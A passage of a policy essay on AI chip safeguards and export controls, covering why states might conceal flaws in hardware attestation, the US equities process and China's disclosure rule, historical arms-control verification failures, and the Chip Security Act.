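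A government that hides a flaw so it can spy may rely on the same safeguard itself. For example, the NSA could find a flaw that let it see what foreign customers ran on NVIDIA's chips, and that also let smugglers forge location reports. If the NSA kept this from BIS, as Swiss intelligence kept the truth about Crypto AG from ministers, BIS would have no warning when a smuggler found the flaw too.

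The third kind of holder is a compliant state that finds a flaw and has no wish to exploit it. It may still stay silent for fear that other members will ask why it was attacking the chips. This fear is reasonable, since Aarne and Petrie count private research into compromising a shared mechanism as mildly uncooperative behaviour. The state may also worry that a less honest member will exploit the flaw after disclosure, before anyone can fix it, or that it will need the flaw itself if a rival is found cheating.

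Suppose a repaired safeguard would be worth 10 to this state, but it expects that reporting the flaw would lose it 8 through suspicion and 5 through giving up its insurance against a cheating rival. Reporting would then leave it 3 worse off. Several states could each find the same flaw, make this calculation, and keep relying in public on a safeguard they privately knew was weak.

### Defeating a mechanism that everyone shares

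Aarne and Petrie consider two kinds of treaty based on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), a design that puts a guarantee processor and an AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. In a verification agreement, the chips only report on what they run, and states punish violations by other means. In a ruleset agreement, the chips themselves block forbidden work, and members can change the rules only by jointly signing an update.

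Under a ruleset agreement, a state that secretly found a flaw that worked on a very large number of chips could become the only state not bound by the rules. It could then refuse to sign any update that would repair the flaw or tighten the rules. Updates would also expire, perhaps after three months, so the same refusal could shut down its rivals' chips while its own kept running. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of such a disadvantage could make ruleset agreements unacceptable to many important states.

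They suggest letting some of the signatories extend the current update when the whole group cannot agree on a new one. Choosing how many is difficult. If one signature is enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones in some of its data centres. If most signatories have to agree, a small group could still threaten to shut down everyone else's chips.

They also model when a state would defect from a treaty between two blocs. Let U be the value of winning an AI race compared with continued cooperation, D the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and F the chance that the first bloc to defect wins. Defection is unattractive as long as

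U × (1 − D) × F < 1

With U = 1.5 and D = 0.1, a bloc should keep to the treaty unless F is above about 0.74. It would still comply after a break that raised F to 0.6, but would cheat if the break raised F to 0.8. Keeping a break secret for longer raises F because it gives the holder more time to build a lead.

On this basis, Aarne and Petrie expect verification agreements to be more stable. A bloc that detects cheating can abandon its own restraint immediately, whereas under a ruleset agreement it would first have to find a way around the restrictions on its own chips. But a break that falsifies reports could delay detection for years. The model probably also understates the temptation to defect, because it treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably not see it that way.

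### The American equities process

The United States has a formal procedure for deciding whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it for espionage, police work or military operations. The government created this Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) in 2010 and kept its existence classified until 2014. Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the steps:

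1. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the vendor sends a description to a secretariat, with a recommendation to disclose or withhold it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which have five days to state how either choice would affect their work.
3. If the agencies disagree, the review board votes.
4. After a decision to disclose, the agency has seven business days to do so. After a decision to withhold, the board reconsiders every year, or within a day of learning that criminals or foreign adversaries are exploiting the flaw.

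The NSA acts as the secretariat, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*. The board also includes the CIA and US Cyber Command, which use flaws, and the Department of Homeland Security, which defends against them. The White House has confirmed that the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, also takes part.

The White House's 2017 charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, makes disclosure the default unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. It also allows compromises, such as telling only American and allied officials at a classified level. If the flaw were in a chip safeguard, the board could warn only BIS. BIS could then stop relying on the affected reports while a treaty partner continued to trust them. However, a sudden change in BIS's inspections might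 reveal the secret.

The public record of results is a one-page document from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. It reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, including ten from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. The office does not know how many of the 39 the vendors patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

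The government has not published how many flaws it kept. Officials have previously said that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws that go through review. If that was true of 2023, the board withheld at most four. However, agencies can exempt flaws from review if they bought them under a non-disclosure agreement or received them from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. Michael Daniel, who advised President Barack Obama on cybersecurity, told Zetter Zero Day that from 2010 to 2013 only the NSA was reviewing its flaws, and it was not doing so in the way the charter required.

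The figures show that the United States gives up some useful secrets. *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (FCW, 2017) quotes an official as saying that these had included "some really exquisite capabilities". The figures don't show what the board would do with a break of a chip safeguard. If the flaw was in the silicon and nobody could patch it, disclosure would help defenders less than usual, and agencies that wanted to keep it secret would have a stronger case. The process is also mostly policy, not law, so a president can change it.

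### China's 48-hour rule

A 2021 regulation requires Chinese providers of network products to report flaws in those products to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. According to the law firm Linklaters, they must do so within two days of discovery, and the rule covers the Chinese subsidiaries of American groups. Those subsidiaries may need an American licence to share the information, and would struggle to get one in two days.

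A company can also tell the vendor. China's foreign ministry told Insurance Journal (2025) that the rules are meant to prevent leaks and that they explicitly support reporting flaws to vendors, including foreign ones. But the ministry that receives the reports may learn of a flaw long before the vendor can fix it. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) warned about this early access and warned that the rule could discourage Chinese researchers from coordinating with vendors.

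Chinese intelligence seems to have access to the reports. Dakota Cary, who studied the regulation, told The World (2024) that companies send their reports to an intermediate organisation whose members include the military and intelligence services. He compared this to the United States requiring every company and researcher to report flaws to its civilian cybersecurity agency, then having the CIA and NSA work with that agency on the database. Duo's *How Security Flaws Became a National Resource in China* reports that at least some foreign firms comply. One of them said it had received no reports in return about flaws others had found in its products.

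It is harder to establish what the intelligence services do with the reports. Duo reports that before the 2021 rule, the security company Recorded Future found that a national database was withholding critical flaws from publication so they could be used in offensive operations. Insurance Journal cites leaked documents from i-Soon, a Chinese company whose employees American prosecutors have charged with hacking for Chinese intelligence. A researcher who studied the documents concluded that a Chinese hacking contest was a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for a ministry. The contest is separate from the reporting rule, so the documents are only indirect evidence of how officials use companies' reports.

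Under a chip treaty, both systems could keep members from learning of flaws in a shared safeguard. A Chinese manufacturer that found a flaw in its version might have to tell its government within two days, but China's treaty partners might never be told. An American agency that bought the same flaw under a non-disclosure agreement could keep it out of the VEP entirely. A treaty that depended on reporting would have to override both arrangements, for example by requiring members to report flaws in the safeguard to a joint body.

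### Hiding knowledge of another state's cheating

A state may also conceal another state's break, even if it cannot use the break itself. Suppose an American agency intercepts messages showing that a treaty partner is forging its chip reports. If the United States announces this, the partner will probably work out how the agency knew and change its communications. If the intercepts are worth 15 units a year and have a 10% chance each year of ending anyway, their expected total value is 15 / 0.1, or 150 units. Exposing the forgery would have to be worth more than that to justify losing them.

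Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, describe this problem in nuclear politics. States often want to reveal what they know about others' violations but hold back to protect their sources and methods. Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organisation can help if it can use secret information without exposing the source. They examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation and new data on intelligence disclosures. They found that as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The rise in sharing supports their argument more directly than the fall in facilities, which could have had many other causes.

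This solution has drawbacks. Carnegie and Carson find that states gain subtle leverage when an organisation handles their secrets, and that the secrecy conflicts with international organisations' commitment to openness. A chip inspectorate that depended on American intelligence, for instance, might learn far more about China's violations than about those of American allies. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also sees risks for the agencies that share intelligence and the organisations that receive it, but considers sharing critical to effective verification.

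A state that won't share its intelligence can still act on it under a cover story, as the Allies did when they sent aircraft to spot U-boats whose positions they already knew. Such a state might ask for a supposedly routine inspection of the right data centre and let the inspectors discover the forgery.

Publicity can also weaken the rules. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that exposing a violation raises the known rate of cheating and makes the violator look more threatening to other states. Governments that understand this expose violations selectively. If a government announced that one member had defeated the chip safeguard, every other member would also learn that it could be done. Silence would hurt members without good intelligence services of their own, because they would go on relying on the forged reports.

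### What could make disclosure worthwhile

A secret break is worth less if other people are likely to find it. If the yearly chance of discovery rose from 20% to 50%, the break worth 50 in the first example would be worth only 20. AI may be raising the chance of discovery for software flaws. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that monthly disclosures doubled in 2026. In *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, Ofonagoro (2026) describes how this could affect intelligence agencies, and Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the VEP has to change to cope. AI may have less effect on flaws that people can find only by opening a chip in a laboratory.

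However, faster rediscovery does not necessarily lead to disclosure. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, a government that expects to lose a secret soon uses it sooner and for smaller stakes. A state that expected to lose its break soon might therefore rush to train a forbidden model. If the vendor rediscovers the flaw, it can warn the relying party, but if another smuggler does, the break stays secret and two parties can use it.

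A state has more reason to disclose a flaw if its own chips share it. An American agency that kept quiet about a weakness in NVIDIA's root of trust would leave American AI companies exposed to the same attack. This incentive exists only if both sides use the same design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that blocs that distrust each other might instead build the protective enclosures for each other's chips, with each trying to make an enclosure the other could not defeat. That could produce stronger enclosures, but each bloc's design would enclose only its rival's chips, so a bloc that found a flaw in its own design would not protect its own chips by reporting it.

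Governments also have to consider leaks. The White House published the VEP charter in 2017 amid concern over classified hacking tools that the government had lost and others had used in large attacks (The Washington Times, 2017). A leak ends the break's usefulness and can also reveal that a government knew of the danger and told nobody. For a treaty member, being exposed could be worse than losing the break, since its partners would assume it had been cheating even if it had not.

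A treaty could also pay for disclosure. Aarne and Petrie propose bug bounties, randomly chosen sample chips for outside researchers to attack, and authorised tests that reward groups, including intelligence agencies, for compromising the chips' production. They also expect intelligence agencies to look for circumvention and probably report it to the treaty's governing body. Carnegie and Carson's work suggests that agencies would report it much more readily if that body could keep their secrets.

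Authorised tests would especially help an honest state that finds a flaw, because they would give it an innocent explanation for having attacked the chips. The compliant state in the earlier example would lose 3 by reporting its flaw, so a reward of 4, or a rule that removed the suspicion, would be enough to change its decision. A cheating state with a break worth 50 would need a reward of more than 50 to report it, and would also have to believe that nobody would investigate what it had already done.

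## Undetected cheating under arms control treaties

If a state secretly defeats a treaty's chip safeguards, a rival that finds out may have reasons to keep quiet. The other members would then depend on what the treaty's inspectors could discover. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have worked under these conditions for decades. They have missed some large weapons programmes, and governments sometimes received clean inspection results while the cheating went on.

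### How much verification is enough

Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Ronald Reagan, gave the US Senate the best-known standard in 1988. Verification is "effective" if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. This allows small violations to slip through, but it sets a deadline for catching large ones:

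time to detect + time to respond < time the violation needs to pay off

Suppose a treaty partner needs 100,000 unmonitored GPUs for a decisive lead and can hide 5,000 a month, so that it reaches that lead after 20 months. If the other members need eight months to respond, perhaps by expanding their own data centres, they have to detect the cheating within the first 12. Verification would fail Nitze's standard if a secret break of the chip safeguards lasted three years, even if inspectors eventually uncovered it. Verification could lose track of 50 GPUs and still meet the standard, though BIS might want to prosecute whoever took them.

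Governments disagree about what counts as significant cheating. The foreword to Krass's study of verification, written at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), acknowledges that verification cannot provide total certainty and says that people who argue about it often disagree, without saying so, about whether arms control is desirable at all.

Nitze was defending the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. Its on-site inspections ended in May 2001, ten years after the two sides had eliminated the missiles. American officials learned of a Russian violation only after 2010, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Even if inspections had continued, they might have missed the violation, because they had concentrated on sites connected with the old missiles.

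### Iklé's question

In 1961, the American strategist Fred Iklé asked what happens after cheating is detected. He pointed out that detection alone does not stop states from cheating, because a state that expects inspectors to catch it will still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*).

He distinguished between restoring the military balance and punishing the violator. Suppose cheating is worth G to a state if it gets away with it, and other states detect it with probability p. If they respond only by restoring the earlier balance, the cheat ends up with nothing when caught and expects to gain

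(1 − p)G

which is positive unless detection is certain. With G = 100 and a 95% chance of detection, cheating is still worth 5. Iklé described this bet, from the cheat's side, as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If the other states also impose a penalty C, cheating stops being worthwhile when

p > G / (G + C)

With a penalty of 25, the chance of detection has to exceed 80% to deter cheating. The formula assumes that detection always leads to punishment. If the other states were only 50% likely to act on a detected violation, a 95% chance of detection would give a 47.5% chance of punishment, and cheating would have an expected value of about 41.

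Iklé doubted that states would keep up the pressure. Punishing a violator might mean higher military spending and a renewed arms race, and the injured state might have other policies it did not want to endanger. Roberts adds that keeping up pressure is harder under treaties with many members, because a violation may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's cheating, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's.

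### Iraq's declared and undeclared uranium

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Iraq promised not to build nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check its nuclear material. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors went twice a year to Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, where they visited two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. These facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about secret work in Iraq, but the agency had no hard information.

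On 27 November 1990, less than four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the IAEA announced that its inspectors could account for all the nuclear material under safeguards in Iraq. A British minister repeated this in Parliament a week later (Hansard, 1990). The statement was correct, but it covered only the material that Iraq had declared.

After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. In its first declaration, in April 1991, Iraq denied having any material usable in nuclear weapons. That June, inspectors arrived unannounced at a military camp, where guards refused to let them in. Two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment for enriching uranium, which can make it usable in bombs.

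In July, Iraq declared three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. In September, inspectors seized a progress report on the design of a nuclear weapon, and Iraqi officials kept them in a Baghdad car park for days to get the documents back.

According to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997), Iraq pursued at least five enrichment methods, which together cost more than $1 billion. Iraq planned to have its first weapon by summer 1991 but was far behind schedule. Its most developed method had produced about 1.3 kg of low-enriched uranium and almost no highly enriched uranium. The IAEA later found no indication that Iraq had succeeded in making a weapon, according to the Acronym Institute.

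Iraq's quickest route to a bomb was to use the highly enriched reactor fuel that inspectors had been counting. In August 1990 its leaders ordered a crash programme to turn this fuel into a weapon within six months. The Middle East Policy Council reports that Iraqi officials later admitted they had planned to divert the fuel after the routine November inspection. The programme fell behind schedule, and Allied bombing stopped it in January 1991. Inspectors normally came in April and November. If Iraq had taken the fuel just after a November visit and kept to its schedule, inspectors would have found it missing about five months later, when the weapon was almost finished. Monthly checks would have left about five months to respond. The IAEA (2025) now aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month.

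Clean inspection results may have made the surprise worse by making governments less watchful. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from an American national laboratory, the former inspector Jacques Baute recalls that the system assumed states would keep their promises. Open sources in the late 1980s showed Iraq's interest in centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Some intelligence agencies had also noticed Iraq's purchases, but nobody made Iraq explain them.

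However, the inspections did not reassure Israel, which bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 because it did not trust Iraq's intentions. Iraq's main enrichment project relied so little on foreign suppliers that hardly anyone outside the project seems to have known of it, so governments might have missed it even if they had been more suspicious. The inspections probably also protected the reactor fuel until 1990, since Iraq could have taken it years earlier if no one had been counting it. The inspections therefore seem to have done more good than harm, even though some governments inferred too much from them.

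### From checking declarations to looking for omissions

The IAEA already had the power to demand special inspections in Iraq, but first used it in 1993, over suspected undeclared material in North Korea. In autumn 1991 its director general, Hans Blix, asked an advisory group for ways to strengthen inspections. This led to Programme 93+2, which began in 1993 and was supposed to report before an NPT conference in 1995. PNNL's interviewees say they learned from Iraq to pay attention to a state's equipment purchases, talk to the people who did the work, and look for undeclared activity at sites inspectors already visited.

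The main result was the Additional Protocol of 15 May 1997. States that adopt it give the IAEA more information and broader access, to raise the chance of finding undeclared material and activities, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *IAEA Additional Protocol*. The protocol is voluntary. Baute warns against calling this access "anytime, anywhere", which inspectors had only in defeated Iraq.

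Where a state applies the protocol faithfully, the IAEA can reach a "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. This means inspectors have found no sign of diversion, misuse of declared sites or undeclared activity. The IAEA had reached this conclusion for 72 countries at the end of 2020, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. The conclusion covers much more than the 1990 statement about Iraq, but it still does not prove that there is no undeclared activity.

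A chip treaty would need a similar change of emphasis. Inspectors looking for GPUs that a state had left off the registry would need records of factory output, imports and electricity use, as well as access to undeclared buildings.

### Syria's missing bombs and Russia's Novichok

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects the destruction of stockpiles under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the OPCW announced in January 2016 that their destruction was complete.

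In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. International investigators held the Syrian government responsible. The January 2016 announcement was still correct, since it covered only the weapons Syria had declared. The OPCW had also openly acknowledged that, since 2014, it had been unable to confirm that Syria's declaration was accurate or complete, as Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) recounts.

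Politicians were less careful than the OPCW. In January 2017, Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, said in a radio interview that Syria had verifiably given up its chemical weapons stockpile. The attack on Khan Shaykhun would have surprised anyone who had heard only her statement, though anyone who had read the OPCW's reports would have known that Syria might still have sarin.

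Direct proof came only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In May 2026, the OPCW reported that its inspectors had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some at sites it considered high-priority, according to the Associated Press (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria finds remnants of Assad’s chemical weapons* lists 54 aerial bombs like those used in a 2017 attack, along with materials for making sarin. The new government had arranged 32 inspection visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

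Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* calls Syria's 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud that inspectors had long suspected but could not prove. The full extent of the fraud is unknown, and Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Arms Control Today that he did not expect ever to have a completely accurate declaration (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). By September 2026, Syria had destroyed at least 42 of the bombs, the first such work since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

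Even so, the 2013 agreement probably left Syrians safer than they would have been without it. Assad kept enough sarin to kill people, but he lost about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that he might otherwise have used. The false assurance came mainly from statements that left out the word "declared", and governments could have avoided it without better inspections.

The OPCW announced in September 2017 that Russia had finished destroying its declared stockpile of almost 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not say who had made it.

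The treaty prohibits any toxic chemical as a weapon, but its lists of chemicals for routine declaration and inspection did not include Novichoks until 2020. An inspector could therefore have correctly counted every listed shell in Russia without learning anything about Novichoks. A bottle of poison is also far too small to be militarily significant, so verification that met Nitze's standard could have missed it, and an "effective" system may still fail to prevent a murder. People who took the 2017 announcement to mean that Russia had no chemical weapons misunderstood what it covered.

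### The Soviet biological programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention offers a comparison because it had no inspections that could give false assurance. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty, then greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s, Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation, developed weapons alongside military laboratories. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

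In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States said the following year that it suspected a treaty violation. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this explanation plausible. The West learned about Biopreparat in detail only in 1989, when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

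During the same period, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons, known as "Yellow Rain", in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts says the administration's failure to make the case led many friendly governments to distrust American evidence. Without agreed inspections, governments had no good way to confirm the true suspicion about Sverdlovsk or settle the weak accusation about Yellow Rain.

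The Soviet programme ran for nearly two decades under the treaty, while Iraq's enrichment programme lasted about a decade. This comparison doesn't show that inspections halved the time, because a war exposed Iraq's programme and a defector exposed the Soviet one. But it does weaken the American argument of 2001 that inspections would give states a false sense of security. Without inspections, states still missed most of a huge Soviet programme for years. They may have had less false confidence than clean reports would have given them, but they gained little from this, because they did not replace the missing inspections with anything that could find Biopreparat.

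### North Korea's plutonium

Inspectors caught a false declaration by North Korea within months. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. In May 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb, from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

Albright (1994) explains in *North Korean Plutonium Production* how the samples contradicted this account. Inspectors wiped the insides of glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians had handled freshly purified plutonium. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 over time. Purification removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the purification took place.

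If t is the number of years since purification, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is

R = e^(λt) − 1

where λ is about 0.0485 per year, because half of any plutonium-241 decays in roughly 14.3 years. For samples taken in mid-1992, plutonium purified a year earlier would have a ratio of about 5%. Two years would give 10%, and three years 16%. A single operation in 1990 should therefore have left only ratios near 10%. The IAEA's results pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

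The inspectors also compared the plutonium with the waste that supposedly came from the same fuel. The two contained different proportions of plutonium-240, which suggested that North Korea had processed other fuel. North Korea replied that old waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the new. Some American and IAEA officials thought its explanations might account for a few of the inconsistencies, but not for the glove-box measurements.

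The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but not whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. To find out, the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites. Inspectors had visited one of them in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building. Older satellite photographs showed two storeys, and somebody had since piled earth around the lower one. North Korea refused to let the inspectors examine the hidden floor. On 1 April 1993, the agency's governing board found North Korea in breach of its agreement, and the IAEA referred the matter to the UN Security Council in its *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

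Governments then faced Iklé's question of what to do after detecting a violation. In 1994, North Korea removed fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors choose the rods they needed to reconstruct the reactor's history. Albright estimated that this fuel contained enough plutonium for four or five weapons. The United States sought UN sanctions, but China and Japan opposed them. The IAEA suspended about $250,000 a year in technical aid, and North Korea left the agency. After former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, North Korea agreed to freeze its programme while it negotiated with the United States.

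The freeze delayed North Korea's nuclear program, but inspectors never got the access they needed. About a decade after the samples were taken, the IAEA still could not verify the 1992 declaration, according to its *Report by the Director General*. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and as of 2022 inspectors had had no access since April 2009, according to Hiroshima for Peace. The sampling had worked about as well as anyone could have hoped, but it did not prevent North Korea from building a nuclear weapon, because other states could not agree on a response strong enough to make it stop.

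### The cheating nobody has found

This history includes only cheating that was discovered, and inspectors had outside help with most of the discoveries. That help came from events such as Iraq's defeat in war, the defection of Biopreparat's director, and the fall of Assad's government. Years of intrusive inspections in Iraq missed the crash programme to use the reactor fuel, which came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August 1995. Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents.

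South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built nuclear explosive devices in the 1980s and secretly dismantled them by 1991, according to SIPRI (2023). It built them before joining the NPT, so this was not cheating under the treaty, but it shows that a state can hide a weapons programme. Without the announcement, the devices might still not be publicly known.

Suppose a cheating government has a one in four chance of collapsing, losing a war or confessing within 30 years, and that outsiders learn of the cheating only if one of these happens. Four exposed programmes would then suggest about 16 in total, 12 of them still hidden. Nobody knows the actual chance of exposure, so nobody can calculate how many programmes remain hidden. If outsiders eventually discover almost all cheating, the list of known cases could be nearly complete.

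The historical record also undercounts verification's successes. A state that considers cheating and decides that inspectors would catch it leaves no case to study. As with cipher machines, historians also write more about the failures than about the many compliant states where inspectors found nothing. We therefore cannot use the known cases to estimate how often verification fails, but they are still a reason to be cautious about combining clean results. If each of the IAEA's 72 broader conclusions had an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be only about 48% (0.99^72).

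### Failures of coverage and failures of the instrument

Circumventing an AI chip safeguard is like hiding weapons or material from arms inspectors, while breaking one is like making the inspectors' instruments give false readings. Iraq's hidden uranium, Syria's undeclared bombs and Russia's alleged Novichok are examples of the first, since the inspectors correctly counted what they were shown. An example of the second would be if Iraq had removed its reactor fuel and the IAEA's measurements had still shown it in place.

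The public history of arms control contains few cases of monitoring instruments failing, probably in part because nuclear and chemical cheats had easier options than defeating them. Iraq had hundreds of buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors never entered, so it did not need to fool them in the few they did enter. Physical evidence is also hard to fake. Although North Korea could refuse access to a building, it could not change how fast plutonium decays, and laboratories in Europe and the United States analysed the samples.

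A third reason is that a failed instrument may leave less evidence than hidden weapons do. Undeclared rockets stay in a depot until someone finds them, but a forged measurement looks like a genuine one in the records, and the forger can stop before anyone checks. We should therefore be slow to conclude from the known cases that instruments rarely fail.

Chip attestation also has gaps in coverage, such as unregistered GPUs and remote rental. While those gaps remain, most cheats will probably use them rather than mount an expensive attack on a chip. But attestation is much more exposed to failures of the instrument than nuclear sampling was, because the inspected party holds the chip that produces the evidence. Closing the gaps, say with a complete registry and strict rental rules, would push a determined cheat towards breaking the chip.

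A relying party could reduce this danger by using the method that worked in North Korea, where inspectors compared the state's declaration with physical traces it had failed to control. A data centre's electricity use and waste heat, for example, depend on how hard its GPUs are working. An operator who forged the chips' reports would also have to make the power meter's readings match, and the meter would need protection too.

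## Chip exports permitted because of a safeguard

A government that can check where its chips are may be willing to export more of them. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Tao Burga, a technology policy researcher, says that verification could let the United States ship more chips to countries it only partly trusts. Chip companies would gain customers, buyers abroad would get chips they could not otherwise have bought, and the United States would get reports on where the chips were. If somebody had secretly broken the safeguard, the United States would have given up its old restriction without getting reliable reports in return.

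### Exemptions and conditional licences

The 2024 report *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, from the American policy research institute RAND, explored exempting chips from export controls if they had built-in limits. It considered two kinds of limit. One was offline licensing, in which a chip stops working when its licence runs out. The other, called "fixed set", would let a chip exchange data at full speed only with a preset group of other chips. If each group had 64 chips, a company that bought 6,400 would have 100 small clusters that it could not easily combine to train a large model.

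An exemption is a permissive way to allow exports of chips with a safeguard, because the built-in limit replaces an official's decision about each buyer. If smugglers found a secret way to remove the limit, they would have ordinary restricted chips, which they might have bought without ever being vetted by BIS.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, suggested a narrower version the same year in *Secure, Governable Chips*. Under conditional licensing, the government would promise to license exports to certain markets once the chips had specified security features. BIS could still refuse later applications if it began to doubt those features, but it would have no such control over chips already exported. In a later report on smuggling, CNAS (2025) urged chip designers to add software that would let an owner prove a chip was not in China.

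rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* explains that, under the US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a company could get National Validated End User status, a type of authorisation, only if it could verify that its chips had stayed in the intended country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named timed replies as one possible method. A separate exception let each firm in a partly restricted country receive up to 1,700 H100s a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a licence. The exception set no national limit, so 20 firms could have imported 34,000 a year.

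BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill covers the two export-control categories for high-performance AI chips and the computers that contain them, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the revised version's main clauses and compares its deadlines with those in the original.

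| Provision in the March 2026 text | Deadline | What Commerce would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted them | One year after enactment (originally 180 days) | Which mechanism to require |
| Companies must tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, or when there is evidence of tampering | Final rule within one year (originally 180 days) | How long companies have to check or repair the mechanism first |
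| Commerce must assess stronger mechanisms | Two years after enactment (originally one year) | Whether to require them, within a further two years |
| Commerce may record the location and user of every exported chip | None | Whether to keep such a record |

The first provision is loosely worded, requiring verification to be reliable only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, companies' own statements and ping-based checks as the options. Commerce could therefore satisfy the Act with anything from a timed cryptographic reply to a signed letter from the company.

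The committee's text describes the inspections as "periodic". Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that inspectors need to arrive at random or on very short notice, because owners who know the date can prepare. The alleged Supermicro scheme, with its dummy servers, supports this objection. But the word "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits, so Commerce could still require them.

The reporting provision would help BIS with visible failures, such as a chip that stops responding or a seal that someone has cut, but much less with hidden ones. A secretly compromised mechanism still indicates that the chip is in the right place, so a company that sees only that signal has nothing to report.

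It is also unclear whether a vendor would have to report a flaw that researchers had demonstrated only in a laboratory. The text refers to evidence that "a product has been subjected to tampering", and a company might argue that "a product" means only a chip it has exported. Commerce could settle the question in its final rule by requiring vendors to report any known way to forge the mechanism's results.

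The Act would not necessarily let anyone stop a diverted chip. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause from an earlier version that barred reading the Act as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, a feature that limits what a chip can do outside an approved area. That clause answers NVIDIA's objection to kill switches, but it leaves BIS unable to act remotely on a report of a diverted chip.

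### The Act's place in the defence bill

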